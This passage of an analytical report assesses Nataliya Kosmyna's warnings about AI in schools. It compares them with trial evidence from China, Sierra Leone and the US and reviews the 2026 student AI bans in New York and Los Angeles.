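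This is evidence against making students struggle alone at the start of every study session. It is much weaker evidence about a whole semester without tools. The participants were also university students who were offered a reward for doing well on the test, and a child learning to read has neither their knowledge nor that incentive.

Building some difficulty into practice looks more promising. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a math program that pushed students toward three correct answers in a row. The requirement by itself did not improve scores on a later test. Students did best when it was combined with AI help, though that result was only marginally significant. This would fit Kosmyna's account of cognitive load, in which students need a reason to keep trying and enough help not to give up.

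### Are younger students hit harder?

The best support for her claim about age comes from China, where exam scores fell by 24% among AI users in lower secondary school and by 17% among those in upper secondary. But teachers told Strömberg and colleagues that the older students had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI. Those differences could cause the gap even if the younger students' brains were no more vulnerable.

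The Chinese results fit poorly with the idea that prior knowledge protects people. The top third of students lost 24%, compared with 16% for the bottom third. Part of this gap arises because the study measures every loss against the overall average and strong students have more marks to lose, but their knowledge clearly didn't protect them. In Sierra Leone, however, students who started out stronger in math gained the most from Gemini. Prior knowledge seems to help students get more out of a well-run lesson with AI, but it doesn't stop them from outsourcing their homework.

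The trial results don't follow a consistent pattern by age either. Young teenagers in Sierra Leone gained, while American undergraduates lost. The comparison is rough because the tools, subjects and countries were so different, but supervision explains the results better than age does.

None of these studies included children under eight, the group that a "GPT kindergarten" would serve. The closest research that Oreopoulos and Low describe is a trial of a literacy platform in US elementary schools. Children used it for only minutes a week, and their achievement didn't improve when human tutors encouraged them to use it more. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how regular use would affect a five-year-old.

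Solid evidence is scarce even for older children. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a pseudonymous newsletter post (L O L G O P, 2026), reports that a Stanford review of 800 studies of AI in schools found only 20 with causal results. Kosmyna's claim that developing brains face the highest risk therefore remains untested, as does any claim that chatbots are safe for kindergartners.

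Her point about consent is ethical, so no trial can settle it. But the largest losses so far came from tools that Chinese teenagers had chosen to use, while students in Tennessee had to attend the sessions and still mostly ignored the tutor. Teenagers evidently have some power to refuse, but a five-year-old has much less and depends on adults to raise the question of consent. Google obtained consent from parents and agreement from students before the trial in Sierra Leone, whereas a school that adopts a chatbot for everyone may never ask for either.

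## What does she want schools and governments to do, and what have they done?

Kosmyna has given her advice to schools in various interviews, most from 2025. She wants evidence before schools adopt AI tools, and she wants students to learn the basics of a subject before using these tools. She does not ask for a general ban.

### What she recommends

She told Chow that she wanted "active legislation in sync" and, more importantly, testing of AI tools before anyone brings them in. On StarTalk, she complained that governments react to AI after it has spread, even though nobody has the data to justify putting it everywhere. In the meantime, she would create spaces where adults could use AI and try to understand it.

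She applied the same standard to Alpha School, which she described as an AI-first school where teachers act as "guides". Venture capitalists were promoting it online, and she asked what proof there was that it was better. She expected it to have some advantages, as any technology does.

She also wants people to learn how to use the tools, but she doubts that companies should do the teaching. She said a ten-hour workshop sponsored by a firm pushing a partnership on the school is not enough. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, had agreed on a $23 million training program with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. New York Times reporter Natasha Singer sat in on a few sessions and described them in PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026). Teachers learned about privacy and practised making lesson plans, emails and songs. Singer found this useful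 but thought the sessions lacked the hard questions that would help students think critically about AI. Her account supports Kosmyna's complaint, though it is only one reporter's impression.

She suggests instead that a class run its own open-source model, which anybody can download and use offline on an ordinary computer. A teacher could train it over the weekend, then go through the results with students on Monday and laugh at its mistakes. The school would not need a deal with a vendor, and students would see that a fluent answer can be wrong. But many teachers would need technical help. A small model's blunders could also mislead students about the much stronger chatbots on their phones, whose errors are harder to spot.

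She suggests a semester without tools followed by a semester with them. The idea is still unproven and is based on nine people from session 4. The school would have to control the timing, because she doesn't trust students to restrict themselves. Within weeks of her paper, OpenAI released ChatGPT's study mode, which students can switch off. She thought features like it should perhaps have been there from the start.

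Schools also have to decide whether a grade measures the student alone, the student working with an LLM, or mainly the LLM. Kosmyna doesn't choose for them, but she cares most about what a person can do, and she trusts teachers to recognize it. The English teachers in her study noticed when several essays came from the same student, while an AI judge her team had set up did not. A school that wants to grade the student alone needs some work done without an LLM. Otherwise homework marks can be misleading, as with the students in China whose homework marks rose while their exam marks fell.

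Finally, she wants larger studies that cover all ages, workplaces and different cultures. Teachers around the world wrote to her, and she worried that schools everywhere would end up with a Western approach. Some people she heard from feared their languages would disappear within five to ten years.

None of this requires schools to give up on AI. Kosmyna said on StarTalk that LLMs need not be "fully" discarded and will have a place in helping people. Brain Bar's speaker profile, *Nataliya Kosmyna*, describes her interest in designing AI that strengthens human thinking. For kindergartners, though, her demand for evidence amounts to a ban for now. She is less clear about teenagers. Discussing a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide, she asked why someone that age was allowed to use such an unstable tool. That is hard to reconcile with giving high-school students a chatbot in their second semester.

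Her views on schools don't seem to have changed since. In April 2026 she told the BBC, as Futurism reported, that the brains of ChatGPT users "didn't fall asleep" but were much less active in areas linked to creativity and processing information. This is a somewhat loose restatement of her study, which mainly measured brain connectivity.

### Did anyone propose "GPT kindergarten"?

In June 2025, Kosmyna forecast that a policy of giving kindergartners a chatbot would appear in six to eight months, between December 2025 and February 2026. No such policy is known from that period.

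*As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) describes three of the large AI deals for schools that governments and companies announced around then. In early November, Microsoft said it would equip and train over 200,000 students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates. The same month, a Kazakh financial company announced a deal with OpenAI to give 165,000 of the country's educators a version of ChatGPT. In December, Elon Musk's company xAI announced a bigger project, an AI tutoring system for El Salvador. The El Salvador project is the closest match to her forecast in timing, and a national tutor could eventually reach young children, but the plan was for schools in general.

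The Emirates also made AI a school subject from kindergarten onward. The government announced this in May 2025, a month before Kosmyna spoke to Chow, so it doesn't confirm her forecast. The policy is also to teach children *about* AI, whereas "GPT kindergarten" suggests a chatbot doing some of the teacher's work. A teacher can explain to five-year-olds that a machine sometimes gets things wrong, and they don't have to talk to one to learn this.

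New Mexico did put AI in front of kindergartners in the school year Kosmyna was worried about, but as a reading test and not a chatbot. Casap explains in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that the state turned in 2025 to Amira, an AI program that listens to five- and six-year-olds reading aloud and flags where they stumble. The state initially required schools to test students from kindergarten to grade 2 with Amira three times a year.

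### The push for a pause

A strong movement has since grown in the United States to keep generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, away from students. In April 2026, a coalition of more than 250 experts and organizations called for a five-year moratorium on all student-facing generative AI in US and Canadian schools, from pre-kindergarten to grade 12. Gioino (2026) reported in *Doctors and education experts who studied AI's impact on the young* that the child-advocacy group Fairplay was leading the coalition. The coalition wants to use the pause for independent audits, a vetting process and a public list of every AI tool in schools. It also wants a permanent ban on any product that fails safety testing.

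Emily Cherkin, who helped write the coalition's report, told Gioino that children who never build skills "have none to offload". Kosmyna makes much the same argument about "the base". The report also draws on her study, which Gioino describes as finding that AI use builds up "cognitive debt" and impairs independent thinking over time. The experiment didn't show that, and the exam results from China would be better evidence for the campaign. Gioino does not name Kosmyna as a supporter, and the coalition's demand is much broader than her proposals.

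At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in June, the witnesses focused on research and training. Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, said there were no high-quality causal studies of AI's long-term effects on students' learning, equity or social and emotional development, according to K-12 Dive. She and Delaware's education secretary, Cynthia Marten, asked for federal research and money to train teachers. Senator Tommy Tuberville said the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would soon study AI in schools.

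Senator Chris Murphy came closest to Kosmyna's demand for testing. In a transcript from his office, he compares AI tools with teachers, who need a license before they enter a classroom, and suggests that experts approve the tools first. Mote replied that Delaware, Utah and Vermont were setting up state "sandboxes" to test them. She also said she would apply "rental car rules" to AI and set the minimum age at 25, when she believes the brain's pathways have "gelled". Taken literally, that would exclude most university students, and Kosmyna has proposed nothing so strict.

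The two largest US school districts, New York and Los Angeles, acted before Congress did, and their restrictions on AI became public on 2 September 2026. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) and the New York City Public Schools policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, give New York's terms. The Los Angeles district confirmed its restrictions to K-12 Dive, and Dale explains how they work in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

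| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students under the ban | Nearly 600,000, from age 2 to grade 8 | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What the ban covers | All software with student-facing generative AI | Generative AI on district devices, or on other devices while students are signed in to a district account |
| How long it lasts | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year, during a review |
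| High-school students | Two 45-minute AI lessons for all; supervised pilots for up to 50,000 | No access |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | May use AI |
| Next step | Recommendations in April 2027 | Recommendations to the board by the end of the school year |

New York makes exceptions for assistive technology, multilingual learners and career courses. It bans companion chatbots in every grade. Any high school can apply to join the pilots, but each student may take part in only one. Students use most of the five tools for less than an hour a week. They use Edia, a math coach, for 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework.

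Los Angeles had previously let students aged 13 or over use approved AI tools after a lesson in digital citizenship. Senior administrators ended this access on their own authority, and board members found out at a committee meeting (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). The administrators said they were following the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. The district had also paid $3 million for an AI chatbot from AllHere, a company that later went bankrupt and whose founder faced fraud charges (Education Week, 2026).

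New York's plan resembles Kosmyna's sequence, but it covers a whole childhood. Students work without AI for years, then use it under supervision and have lessons about it. Los Angeles has so far adopted only the period of work without AI. New York's announcement and policy page don't mention Kosmyna or her study, and neither do Blume or Dale in their reports on Los Angeles. There is no evidence that she advised either district.

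Other big districts still allow AI. Oliveira notes in *New York and Los Angeles Ban Student-Facing AI (For Now)* that Chicago and Clark County, Nevada, let schools use approved tools. Miami-Dade has been rolling out Google's Gemini to more than 100,000 high-school students. Singer told PBS that before choosing Gemini, staff spent months saying awful things to rival chatbots and trying to get answers out of them. They then trained more than 1,000 teachers. Miami-Dade did test chatbots before adopting one, but a chatbot can pass those tests without helping students learn.

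### Who has tested the tools?

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended the moratorium on grounds that Kosmyna would recognize. In a transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office (2026), he says he has not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. He is close to right, since the small gains in Tennessee's middle schools may have had little to do with the AI tutor. The causal papers in the Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues gave mixed results for AI use by students.

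Companies that sell to schools publish little evidence to fill the gap. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a September brief from the curriculum reviewer EdReports, covers the public materials of ten providers, from large publishers to digital start-ups. Only one cited third-party evidence on student outcomes for its AI tool. Others often cited research done on an established product before it had AI features, sometimes on the same page that advertised the new feature. Nearly all said in some form that teachers trusted them, usually without explaining how they knew.

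EdReports didn't test the products, and the ten companies it looked at don't represent the whole market. Some may have good results that they haven't published. Only one company had outside evidence, and that study may be weak, since EdReports didn't judge the study's quality. But a school official choosing a product would have much the same information.

Independent reviewers have concentrated on safety. EdReports notes that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that had rated more than 2,800 education products for learning potential, paused those reviews in January 2026 to assess the risks of AI. New York City's approval process covers privacy and security, and the district promises to add instructional effectiveness. It has already approved the tools for its high-school pilots but is still developing a plan to evaluate them. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for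 Schools* that the new commitments Microsoft made to schools in December were also about safety and privacy.

A pause will not produce the missing evidence by itself. New York's pilots are all in high schools, and the recommendations are due before the school year ends. By April 2027, the city may have learned something about 15-year-olds, but its pilots won't show whether AI helps or harms eight-year-olds. A five-year moratorium would have the same problem unless researchers could run small trials with young children whose parents consented, while other schools waited.

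### Objections to the bans

Some critics fear that bans will take away useful tools along with chatbots. Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, cites Amira, New Mexico's reading screener. It flagged 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, which is in line with national estimates. The previous computer test had flagged 45%. Casap attributes many of the earlier flags to children whose first language wasn't English. If he is right, the new test spares many children a false label and leaves more help for those who need it.

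However, a more plausible overall rate doesn't prove that Amira picks out the right children or that those children go on to read better. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused the screener because of parents' concerns that the company was using recordings of children's voices to train commercial products.

Casap accepts that the bans in New York and Los Angeles target generative tools, which Amira is not. New York also exempts screening tests from its screen-time limits, so its rules seem to allow a program like Amira. It is less clear whether Los Angeles would allow it, because the district's filter blocks any website or app categorized as an AI tool. A district could avoid this problem by basing its ban on what the software does with the child.

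The other main objection is that students will use AI elsewhere. In a Common Sense Media survey, more than half of the teenagers whose school had blocked an AI tool switched to a personal device, according to EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026). Yvette Renteria, Common Sense Media's chief program officer, supports a pause for now, and her team has not yet found a chatbot it considers valuable for children's learning. But she compares bans on their own to abstinence-only sex education and wants schools to teach students about AI during the pause.

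The Los Angeles policy has a serious weakness because the district has no rule against using AI for schoolwork on a personal device, and its filter works on those devices only while a student is signed in to a district account. A block on school laptops would hardly reduce the kind of homework outsourcing seen in China. For teenagers, changing what counts toward a grade would probably do more. A ban is easier to enforce with kindergartners because few of them have their own phones.
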